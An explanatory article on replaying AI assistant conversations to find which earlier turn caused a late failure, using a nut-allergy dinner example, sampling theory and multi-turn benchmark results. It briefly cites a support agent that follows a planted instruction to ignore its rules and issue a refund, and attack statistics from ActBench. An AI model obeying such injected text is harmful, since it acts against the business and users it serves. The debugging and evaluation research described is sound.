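# Replaying conversations to find which turn caused a late failure

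## Late failures and the ways to test an earlier turn

Conversation replay is a way to find which message in a long exchange with an AI assistant led to a mistake that appeared only later. An investigator takes the record of a conversation that went wrong, changes one earlier message, lets the assistant continue from there, and checks whether the mistake comes back. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adapts the technique from software debugging tools that record every unpredictable input to a program so that an engineer can run the same execution again. Here it is used to study late failures, which are contradictions, wrong results or failures to follow an instruction that become visible well after the conversation began.

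Suppose a user is planning a dinner with an assistant's help. In their first message, the user mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts. Two exchanges later, the assistant summarizes the plan but leaves out the allergy, and the user doesn't notice. In their fifth message, the user asks for "something like pesto" to go with the pasta. The assistant tentatively adds a green sauce to the menu, and the conversation moves on to wine and timing. When the user later asks for the recipe, the assistant suggests a walnut sauce.

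*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes a conversation as (U1, A1, ..., UT, AT), where U is a user message, A is the assistant's reply and T is the number of exchanges. Each message counts as a turn. In the dinner conversation, the allergy comes up in U1, the faulty summary in A3, the pesto request in U5 and the walnut sauce in A8. A finished conversation gets an outcome score, Y. Here Y is 1 if A8 proposes something every guest can eat and 0 if it doesn't, so the recorded conversation has Y = 0. Other tasks need scores between 0 and 1.

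### How a chat model writes a reply

A chat model keeps no running memory of a conversation. *Conversation state*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, calls each request "independent and stateless". To get A8, the application sends the whole conversation again, from U1 through U8, and the model processes it as one long input. That input includes the assistant's seven earlier replies, so A3's summary is part of what the model uses to write A8. It also includes U1, which mentions the allergy, so the walnut sauce is more puzzling than simple forgetting.

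Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default and adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Replay depends on being able to do this. A developer can add a sentence to A3 that the model never produced, and the model will continue as if it had written that sentence itself.

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an application may shorten the history of a very long conversation to make it fit. A8 might then be based on an abridged version of U1, and a faithful replay has to use that version. Replies can also contain blocks of intermediate reasoning that the user never sees, which Anthropic tells developers to send back unchanged. An investigator who blanks the visible text of A3 but leaves such a block in place may not have removed much of A3's content.

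A model writes each reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model uses the whole context to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the context and starts again. A token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is now a setting called temperature, not the number of exchanges. In the paper's toy example, a support agent has four possible next tokens, for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The most likely token's probability rises to about 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and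 falls to about 45 percent at a temperature of 2.

At the middle setting, the agent does something other than look up the order more than a third of the time, and every later token depends on that different start. A8 also varies on the same input, so one draw may begin a recipe with walnuts and the next with basil.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top token, doesn't prevent this on shared servers. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one question about Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because a server groups requests into batches, and the batch size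 changes the order in which it adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums very slightly different. When the researchers swapped in routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Few people who replay conversations through a commercial service can do the same, and as Shah points out, some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting.

### Where a failure shows and where it began

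The dinner conversation visibly fails at A8, but it may have gone wrong earlier. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made in the step before, so a developer who adds a guard only to the step that issues the refund doesn't change that decision.

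People who read transcripts get the same advice. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) recommends looking for the first failure, because it often causes the later ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells the model that reads its failed runs to skip a later step that only repeats or amplifies an earlier mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the bad step may be an interpretation of an earlier exchange, which the model then carried forward.

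Applying this to the dinner makes A3 the obvious suspect, but the transcript is consistent with other explanations too. The word "pesto" at U5 may have made the model more likely to suggest nuts, since pesto normally contains them, and the summary may have made no difference. Or the model may have sampled an unlucky token at A8 and would have offered a safe sauce nine times out of ten. The transcript isn't enough to tell which is right, because it records only one path through the conversation and each explanation depends on what would have happened on another.

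A quick check before any replay is to reduce the failure to a single question, as hamel.dev suggests. Here, that could be something like "One guest is allergic to nuts; suggest something like pesto." If the model still suggests walnuts, the long history probably didn't cause the failure.

Careful readers of a transcript still disagree about which step caused a failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failed runs for which a panel of annotators had agreed on the responsible step. They found the label uncertain in 14, and in seven of those they could see no clear error at the marked step. They call a cause inferred from a log an "untested hypothesis", and they test it by changing the suspect step and running the system again from there. The hypothesis gains support if the failure goes away, and loses support if the failure persists even though the system followed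 the change. In their experiments this settled between 30 and 60 percent of the hypotheses, depending on the task. They also found that different changes could each fix the same run, so a successful repair at A3 would not rule out U5 as a cause.

### Three ways to change a turn

Ablation removes what a turn contained. Deleting A3 outright would leave two user messages in a row, so Li and colleagues keep the slot and fill it with a neutral placeholder, "Acknowledged." If A8 then comes out free of nuts, something in A3 was contributing to the failure. Ablation can't show which part, because the placeholder replaces the whole summary, including the parts that were sound. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal because taking a step out puts the system in a state it would not normally reach, and its behaviour there may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. A placeholder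 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an assistant would rarely reply "Acknowledged." to a request for a dinner plan.

Editing replaces the recorded words with chosen ones. The investigator could add "one guest can't eat nuts" to the summary at A3 and leave the rest alone, which targets the suspected defect much more precisely than ablation does. The investigator could also edit the user's turns, for example by changing U5 to "a green herb sauce". But an edit can give the model too much help. If the new A3 ends with "so use sunflower seeds in the sauce", a safe A8 shows little more than that the model can follow a hint. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) guards against this in its benchmark, where one model proposes a single corrected action for another model's failed run. The benchmark discards the free-text parts of the correction, such as the stated reason for a refund,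 so that no advice gets through.

Resampling has the same model write the turn again from the same preceding context. For A3, the model receives U1 to U3 and its own first two replies, then writes a new summary. Only some of these summaries will mention the allergy. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* makes resampling its main operation because every version is something the model might have written. But if the model leaves the allergy out of nearly every summary, resampling A3 will hardly change Y, and A3 will look harmless even though an edit would have shown that it wasn't. Resampling in this sense also doesn't work on U5, because a person wrote it.

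### Frozen and regenerated continuations

After making any change at A3, the investigator must decide how to handle the five assistant replies that follow, A4 to A8. In a frozen continuation, A4 to A7 stay as recorded and the model writes only a new A8. In a regenerated continuation, the model writes all five again, each based on the new replies before it.

| Turns | Frozen continuation | Regenerated continuation |
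|---|---|---|
| Everything before A3 | as recorded | as recorded |
| A3 | changed | changed |
| U4 to U8 | as recorded | as recorded |
| A4 to A7 | as recorded | new |
| A8 | new | new |

The frozen version needs only one new reply per run, and it is close to what many developers already do. hamel.dev describes "N-1 testing", in which a tester supplies all but the last turn of a real conversation and looks at what the model does next. The frozen version can miss the cause of a failure when a later turn repeats the original mistake. Suppose A4 had repeated the plan from A3, again leaving out the allergy. If an investigator fixes A3 and freezes the rest, the mistake remains in A4, so A8 may fail just as before and the investigator may wrongly conclude that A3 didn't matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* explains that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a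 large total effect, purely because it changed what a later step did.

Regenerating the later replies captures such effects, but the recorded user messages then no longer fit. If the new A5 offers two sauces instead of one, the recorded U6 won't choose between them, because the user never saw that offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their effects as conditional on the recorded user messages. They use both designs. In one, they blank out every earlier assistant reply and regenerate only the final one. In the other, which they call Turn Surgery, they blank out a single reply and let the model rewrite all the later ones. Both kinds of change shift final scores, upwards in some conversations and downwards in others.

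### The unedited replay

Suppose the investigator adds the allergy to A3, regenerates the rest, and A8 turns out to be a nut-free basil sauce. This repair is weak evidence on its own, because the model might have arrived at basil anyway on a second try. To check, the investigator has to run an unedited replay, which regenerates the conversation from the same point with nothing changed, several times, and count how often the failure returns.

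Canale and Soulis build it into their score under the name "paired placebo". Their agents work in a simulated back office, handling refunds, recalls and stock. For a suggested correction at some step, the benchmark restores the exact state before that step, applies the correction and lets the agent finish five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

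score = (mean of Y after the corrected action) − (mean of Y after the original action)

Subtracting the second term removes the agent's own chance of recovering and any effect of the restart itself. It also removes random variation on average, but a single comparison with five runs on each side still contains a lot of it.

Canale and Soulis's selection of test cases shows roughly how much difference the subtraction can make. Across several hundred first attempts at tasks, the agents produced 124 clean failures. Canale and Soulis had the agents try each of those tasks twice more, and only 78 qualified as systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. They then ran five unedited replays of each of the 78 and dropped 16 because the agent succeeded in at least two of the five without help. The remaining 62 failures had an average spontaneous success rate of 3.5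 percent. So the correction is small for a persistent failure, but for a failure picked at random from a log it could account for the whole apparent repair.

Restarting a conversation partway through can change the model's output even if the text is the same. Servers cache and reuse intermediate results for text they have already processed. A conversation that grew turn by turn will have used this cache at almost every step, but a replay that begins in the middle may not. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of caching on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, always taking the top token and sending one request at a time. Repeated runs matched token for token with the cache off. With it on, one small open model's output differed from its no-cache run in 37 percent of tasks at ordinary numerical precision and in 82.5 percent when compressed to four bits. In a companion test on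 school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so this looks more like noise than a steady push towards failure. An unedited replay that starts from the same point as the edited one, under the same server settings, should be subject to the same kind of noise.

For a fair comparison, the unedited replay must regenerate the same later turns as the edited one. If the edited replay regenerates A4 to A8, the unedited one must too, with A3 left as recorded. If the edited replay is frozen, the unedited one regenerates only A8. The edited replay also needs repeating. Li and colleagues took 60 conversations, picked the single-turn change with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more at temperature zero. In 43 conversations, all three runs agreed on whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing.

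## What it means to say a turn caused a failure

Suppose A8 is safe far more often in repeated replays with the allergy added to A3 than in the unedited replays. The claim that the faulty summary caused the walnut sauce can mean several things, and this result may support only one of them.

### Three effects of one edit

A corrected A3 can change A8 in three ways. The model reads A3 itself when it writes A8. It also reads A4 to A7, which might have been different after a better summary. The user reads A3 too, and might have written something else from U4 onwards.

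The *direct effect* covers only the first route, and an investigator measures it by comparing edited and unedited frozen continuations. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses the statistical term "controlled direct effect" for the effect of changing what the model sees while the rest of its situation stays as it was. The *recorded-user effect* adds the second route, and measuring it requires regenerated continuations, which Li and colleagues use in *Turn Surgery*. The *full effect* adds the third route, in which the user responds to the changed conversation.

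The table gives invented success rates for the dinner, assuming that the recorded A4 repeated the plan without the allergy.

| Effect | New after A3 | Safe A8 with A3 as recorded | Safe A8 with A3 corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A8 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Recorded-user | A4 to A8 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Full | A4 to A8, U4 to U8 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The direct effect is small because the frozen A4 still leaves out the allergy. The full effect is smaller than the recorded-user effect because many users would have spotted the omission in A3 and complained at U4, which reduces the damage from the faulty summary. The recorded user missed the omission, so a replay with recorded messages makes the user miss it every time. With other numbers, the full effect could be the largest, for instance if a user who saw the allergy in the summary then asked for "a nut-free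 pesto".

An experiment on invented census records shows the first two kinds of effect in real model output. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, make up people one attribute at a time, with sex near the start, followed by attributes such as marital status and occupation, then income. They changed a person's sex and regenerated only the income, which gives a direct effect. They also regenerated everything after the changed word. Either way, changing men to women left most of their incomes the same or lower, and changing women to men left most of theirs the same or higher. The changes in income varied more when the attributes in between could change too. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing those records would not have revealed the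 effect.

When the assistant can act as well as talk, a turn can also cause a later failure by changing the state of the world. If the assistant had ordered the groceries at A6, including walnuts, an investigator who corrected A3 but left the order in place would create a situation that would hardly ever arise, in which the summary is careful but the order still contains walnuts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the total effect then requires restarting from before the order, or changing the history and the state of the world together. The effect through the state of the world can be large. In ChainSWE, a test of coding agents that they summarize, agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each bug came with a correctly reset code base, and 36.5 percent when they had to continue from the code left by earlier fixes.

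*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the total effect of one agent's action into a part that passes through the later actions of all the agents and a part that passes through how the environment changes. It then divides the first part among the individual agents. A user is one of the agents in a conversation, so in principle the same method could estimate how much of A3's effect went through the user. It would need a model of how that user decides what to write, but a transcript contains only one reply to each message. In the dinner example, we don't know what the user would have typed at U4 after a correct summary.

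### This failure, or failures like it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish pathwise questions, which are about one conversation, from distributional questions, which are about a rate. "Did the faulty summary cause this walnut sauce?" is pathwise, and "Do faulty summaries make unsafe recipes more likely?" is distributional. Answering the two kinds of question requires different evidence.

The answers can differ. In the table, one run in five still ends with an unsafe sauce after the summary is corrected and the assistant's later turns are regenerated, so this conversation might have failed even with a correct summary. Conversely, a stray word at A6 could have caused the failure in this run even if it hardly changes the rate. A developer deciding whether to change how the assistant writes summaries needs the rate, while someone asking what went wrong on the evening of an allergic reaction wants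 to know about that single case.

A claim about rates needs a comparison, which a count of failures alone doesn't provide. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which agents faced attacks. Among the successful attacks where they could label how the harmful content arrived, 84.9 percent came through the responses of outside services, but so did 84.6 percent of all labelled task pairs. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so we can't tell from the data whether the channel made any difference. Finding a faulty summary in most failed dinner conversations would be just as uninformative if most successful ones had a faulty summary too.

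To say that a turn caused the failure in a single run, the investigator has to know how that run would have gone if only that turn had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask for exact replay, in which two continuations with the same random inputs match bit for bit, and they show that replay can easily go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task with a fixed sequence of actions and no language model, so occasional tool failures were the only source of randomness. They restored each state five times from identical snapshots, with the same random seed as the original run. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

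The snapshots did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong place. Saving that position as well removed every disagreement. The final grade never differed in any condition, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

### What a sampling model would have written

A language model's random inputs are the draws that pick each token. People disagree about whether those draws belong to "everything else".

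Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that they don't. On this account, to find out what the model would have written after a different input, one runs the model on that input. If x and y are the recorded input and output, and x\* is the changed input, then

P(the output would have been y\*, given x, y and x\*) = P(y\* given x\*)

The right-hand side does not depend on the recorded output y. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics* and derives it from a general theory of causal models in which chance is basic. In that theory, the record shows only what a mechanism did with the input it actually got, not what it would do with another. Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so changing the prompt changes the input for every later token, and each one has to be drawn again.

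In a conversation, this means regenerating the continuation. The exception is when the application shortens the history. If A3 had dropped out of the context by A8, and the shortened text was the same with and without the edit, then the input to A8 would be unchanged, and Beckers's general theory would also keep the recorded A8.

Chatzi and colleagues take the opposite view, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They keep the original draws and change only the input. For that they need a rule that says how a draw turns into a token, and both groups use the *Gumbel-max* method. For every token t in the vocabulary, the software draws a separate random number U(t) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It then selects

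the token t with the largest value of log P(t) + U(t)

This method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability, so readers can't distinguish its output from ordinary sampling. But it separates the process into P(t), which depends on the text, and U(t), which doesn't. To find what the model would have written after an edit, one recomputes P(t) and reuses U(t).

To see the difference, suppose A8 has reached the word that names the main ingredient, and the only possible tokens are "walnut" and "basil". The model chose "walnut", which had probability 0.7 with the faulty summary but has probability 0.5 with the corrected one. Would the model still have written "walnut" with the corrected summary?

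- On the simple view the recorded choice is irrelevant, so the answer is 0.5.
- On the Gumbel view the recorded choice is a clue to the draws. Before the edit, "walnut" won whenever its random number was no more than 0.85 below that of "basil", since log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 0.85. After the edit it wins only when its number is the higher of the two. All the draws that pass the second test also pass the first, so the chance that "walnut" survives is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

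If the model had chosen "basil", that token would certainly stay under the Gumbel view, because the edit made it more likely. This is an example of *counterfactual stability*, which means that a recorded token can be replaced only by one whose probability rose relative to its own.

The two views give the same rates across many conversations, so an investigator asking about rates doesn't have to choose between them. For example, suppose 70 of 100 conversations have "walnut" and 30 have "basil". Under the Gumbel view, 20 of the 70 change to "basil" and the 30 that already have "basil" stay the same, which leaves 50 with "walnut". The simple view also gives 50.

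### The case for each view

The best argument for fixed draws is how they handle an edit that has no effect. Suppose an earlier remark about wine has no influence on the sauce, so "walnut" has probability 0.7 with or without it. On the simple view, removing the remark would have given this conversation a 30 percent chance of a safe sauce, which makes the remark look like part of the cause. On the Gumbel view, the walnut sauce stays because the draws are fixed, which seems right. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that an intervention gives only new samples unrelated to the string the model actually produced, while a counterfactual is about that string. A defender of the simple view can reply that unedited replays would also come out safe 30 percent of the time, so the remark's measured effect is zero. That reply works, but it gives a difference between two rates, and the question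 was about one conversation.

Fixed draws also keep the comparison closer to the recorded text. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 prompts, replaced one random token in each, and let the model continue with either new or saved draws. For both models they tried, saved draws gave text closer to the original than new draws did, but the text still drifted. In one story they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve. With saved draws the opening stayed word for word the same, but the plot later changed so that Maeve gets her lost love back, while Lyra loses everything that matters to her. The draws are tied to positions in the text, so after an edit that makes a reply longer, the same draw may land on a different part of the sentence. Shah would need shared draws to isolate a step's direct effect, but leaves them for later work because they are hard to keep aligned once the contexts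 diverge.

Beckers thinks the theory should treat a language model's sampling as real chance, as people who use the model do. A real computer produces each random draw from a formula and a starting number, which might be the time of day. If the theory took this literally, what the model "would have written" could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

A more serious objection is that replays can't show which draws before the edit pair with which draws after it. Imagine 100 equally likely draws, 70 of which give "walnut" before the edit and 50 after it. The number that give "walnut" both times could be anything from 20 to 50, depending on how the sampler works. So the chance that this particular "walnut" would have survived is between 0.29 and 0.71. More replays don't narrow this range, because they only estimate the 70 and the 50. The simple view's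 answer is the middle of the range. With two tokens, the Gumbel answer is the upper limit, so the edited turn gets the least blame the two rates allow. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the sampling rule is an assumption and defend theirs mainly by its long use in research on human choice. Chatzi and colleagues also say that other rules are worth trying.

With more than two possible tokens, stability alone doesn't determine the probabilities. Beckers cites an example with three outcomes in which rerunning on the changed input gives probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and the Gumbel method gives 0.35, 0 and 0.65, although both respect stability. The Gumbel method's bias towards the recorded output can also make a late failure harder to explain, because someone looking for the cause often wants a small edit that leads to a very different ending, and the bias makes such endings rarer.

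For purposes that do call for similarity, Beckers proposes keeping the simple view and excluding the outcomes that stability forbids. The resulting rates can then differ from the actual ones, as in the walnut example. When the record has "walnut", both words remain allowed and "walnut" is chosen again with probability 0.5. When the record has "basil", "walnut" is forbidden. Over 100 conversations, this gives 35 with "walnut", while actually running the edited conversation gives 50. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) regard agreement with the actual rate as a condition for any well-defined method in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*.

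Pona and colleagues raise a different objection to fixed draws, that they preserve the token but may lose its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the draws from the bear scene makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent had just shown caution. Their method first labels each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carries that over instead. For the dinner, the label could be "contains nuts" or "contains no nuts", which is closer to what the investigator cares about than any one word in the recipe. But someone has to choose the labels, and different labels can give a different answer.

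The case for holding hidden conditions fixed is stronger when those conditions are in the world outside the model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an operator who asks a model to configure a mobile network and later wonders what a different request would have done. They saved the model's draws and used a simulator to infer the network conditions at the time. Their reconstructed data speeds had an average error of 0.15, against 0.28 for running the new request. This doesn't settle the dispute about sampling, because they defined the true answer as a rerun with the same random seed, which assumes that conditions carry over. That assumption is sensible for the network, because the phones would have been in the same places whatever the operator requested. It is also sensible for the user in the dinner conversation, who should still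 have the same guests and taste in food when answering a corrected A3, even if the model's draws are new.

### What a closed model allows

Only the simple view is practical with a closed model that people reach through a company's service, because it only requires sending an edited conversation and collecting several replies. The Gumbel method as Chatzi and colleagues run it requires control of the sampler during the original conversation, so that the software can save the sampler's state at each token. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because an edited input can have a different number of tokens.

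Ravfogel and colleagues can start from existing text. They infer random numbers that would have made the original model choose the recorded token at each position, then apply those numbers to the changed model. This requires the model's score for every token in the vocabulary. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so they get a range of possible alternatives instead of one. Both groups used open models. Pona and colleagues' method needs only samples because it ignores the individual tokens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and it was unavailable on the one service route they tried.

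For most deployed assistants, an investigator can estimate how much the faulty summary raises the chance of an unsafe sauce. Estimating the probability that it caused this particular sauce also requires assuming something about the random draws that nobody outside the company can check.

### How deleting a turn can fool the score

All of this depends on a well-defined outcome score Y, because a badly defined one can produce a large effect unrelated to the assistant's behaviour.

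Suppose the investigator defines a failure as "A8 breaks an instruction in the conversation" and has another model judge each replayed transcript. The investigator then deletes U1, where the user mentioned the allergy. A8 offers walnut sauce again, but the transcript no longer contains an instruction against nuts, so Y goes from 0 to 1. By the rule used so far, U1 caused the failure, even though the user was right to mention the allergy and the guest is still allergic.

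When the failure is a contradiction, deleting turns to find the cause can also implicate a correct turn. Suppose the assistant correctly says in A2 that a recipe serves six, then says in A7 that it serves four. Deleting either turn removes the contradiction, so the test implicates A2 as much as A7. A score that measures only whether two turns conflict can't show which one was wrong.

In both examples, the deletion changed the standard but not the behaviour. The remedy is to write down the standard before the first replay and keep it outside the transcript. For the dinner, it could be "Y is 1 if every guest can eat the sauce in A8, and one guest is allergic to nuts". The scorer gets this rule and the new A8, and doesn't need to see the edited history. Under this rule, deleting U1 probably lowers Y, since the prompt no longer mentions the allergy, and U1 is correctly identified as a helpful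 turn. For the recipe, the rule should give the true number of servings, and the scorer should check A7 against it whether or not A2 has been deleted.

In some contradictions, neither statement is factually wrong, as when an assistant first recommends red wine and later white. The investigator has to decide in advance which statement has priority. If the assistant should stick to its first recommendation unless the user asks for a change, the scorer compares the later reply with the first one in the record, even in replays where the model didn't see it.

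Li and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the final reply with each task's original test, such as running the code it contains or comparing a number with the known solution, so blanking an assistant turn can't change what counts as correct. Everyday conversations rarely come with such a test. Shah lets users of the software supply the outcome function and advises using a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement, because the judgement adds noise of its own.

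The rule also has to cover legitimate changes. In a replay, a live or simulated user might read the corrected summary and reply that the guest with the allergy has cancelled. The rule "no nuts" would then wrongly mark a walnut sauce as a failure, while "every guest who is coming can eat it" would correctly accept it.

A turn can cause a failure without being a mistake, and even a well-chosen score doesn't separate the two. Changing "something like pesto" at U5 to "a green herb sauce" might make A8 safe in nearly every run, perhaps only because A3 had already dropped the allergy. U5 would be a cause by any of the definitions above. But the user was entitled to ask for pesto, and an assistant that had been told about the allergy should have been able to suggest one without nuts.

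## Experiments that blank out earlier assistant turns

Few everyday conversations have a reliable test of the final reply, so researchers often turn a problem with a known answer into a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced the method that later experiments use. They split a problem that normally fits in one message into pieces called *shards*, which a simulated user reveals over several turns.

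One example is an arithmetic problem about a boy named Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60 for a snowball fight. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the numbers one message at a time. A second language model plays the user. It can see all the shards, and each turn it picks the one that fits best and rewords it to suit the conversation.

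An assistant that knows the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, but hasn't yet heard about the melting, may answer "three hours" when the right answer is five. This premature answer then stays in the conversation, like the faulty summary at A3 in the dinner example, and may make a wrong final answer more likely.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 sharded tasks, ten times each. Scores averaged 39 percent lower than when the models got the whole task in one message. Models kept about 95 percent of their original score when they received all the shards together as a bulleted list, so the splitting and rewording didn't cause the drop. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points.

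Laban and Hayashi blame this partly on models that answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. In one test that fits this explanation, the user restated every shard in one last message after a sharded conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 percent, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but 90.9 percent when the same list was the only message. So something in the earlier conversation still lowered the score after the model had all the facts. The test can't show whether the cause was the assistant's early answers or the extra text, because it left both in place.

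### Reduced histories in real chats

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested models with the assistant's earlier replies removed from the history. They used 350 logged conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models generated frozen continuations, replying to each user message from the second onwards, once with the full history and again with several reduced versions of it.

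GPT-5 compared each reply from a reduced history with the one from the full history, in random order, and picked a winner or declared a tie on quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The table shows how many models did at least as well with a reduced history as with the full one, allowing for a small gap.

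| What the model could see | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, and a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the current user message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models could often manage without most of the history, but blanking every earlier assistant reply usually lowered quality somewhat. The effect depended on what the user was asking. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the later user messages as new requests that made sense on their own, and for those the earlier replies made little difference. But a model can't properly answer a follow-up such as "reflect on your response" without seeing that response. For follow-ups, replies generated from the blanked history won only about 40 percent of comparisons for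 Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 30 percent for GPT-5.2.

The logged replies came from other, mostly older models, so the four models were reading a history they hadn't written. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history, two of the three open models did better with those replies blanked out than with them kept. GPT-5.2 still did better with its replies than without.

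A related experiment is a reason to be careful with verdicts from a single judge. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests having a second model work out what the user wants and rebuild the context around that. On real chats, GPT-5-mini as judge strongly preferred replies from the rebuilt context to replies from a history without assistant turns. In one check, three other judges compared the same replies and preferred the ones from the history without assistant turns.

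Summaries may also work less well when an early reply contains a mistake. In the same paper, a model condensed the history of 107 sharded database problems faithfully, without looking for errors. The assistant answered 53.3 percent correctly with the condensed history and 56.1 percent with the full one, which is not a clear difference. A faithful summary of Jay's conversation would still include the "three hours".

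### How common is context pollution?

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, made-up details or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code.

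To estimate how often this happens, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 of the conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3 percent), and 39.3 percent of the conversations had at least one. The most common problem was a reply that followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction.

They then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories and replaced all the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or from random code files. GPT-5.2 regenerated each reply, and the judge found no pollution in any of the 96. This rules out length as the cause, but the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a false fact can't carry over from an earlier reply that has been replaced with unrelated text. As with deleting the allergy message from the dinner conversation, the edit changes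 what could count as a failure. The judge's confidence in its original flags was also only moderate, at about 0.75 on average, so some flags might have gone away if GPT-5.2 had regenerated the replies from the original history. Measuring the effect of the filler requires comparing the two sets of regenerated replies.

The filler also made the conversation strange. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". We may not learn much about ordinary conversations from how a model behaves in that context.

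So 14 percent is a model's estimate, from reading the transcript, of how often a reply shows signs of an earlier one. The share of replies that failed because of an earlier turn could be higher or lower, since some flagged replies would have been just as bad without the earlier text, and an earlier reply can make a later one worse without leaving visible signs.

Huang and colleagues also tried 103 of the sharded arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Blanking the earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy the models had lost. In one recovered case, a flawed line of reasoning had persisted over several turns until the model concluded that the problem was impossible.

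### Blanking every earlier reply

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale, with 627 sharded tasks and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Four of the six kinds of task had right or wrong answers: function calls (which they call Actions), Python code, database queries and arithmetic. The other two, table captions and document summaries, had scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

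They first replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577. This gain of .027 is probably real, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from .013 to .041. But the five models had lost about .186 on average, with a range of .137 to .224, when the task moved from one message to several. Blanking the replies therefore recovered only about a seventh of the loss, even though the user's messages still contained everything the model needed.

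The placeholder may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues told their models that the placeholders stood for replies the user had already received. Without that explanation, a model given a row of "Acknowledged." replies may continue the pattern or respond only to the last shard. If so, the experiment underestimates how much harm the original replies did.

The average also combines large effects in opposite directions. Blanking raised the score on Actions by .223 and lowered it on Code by .133. It helped four of the models on average but lowered DeepSeek's score by .149. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues' results don't test, is that an early draft of a program often contains work worth keeping, while an early function call is more likely to contain a wrong guess that the model then repeats.

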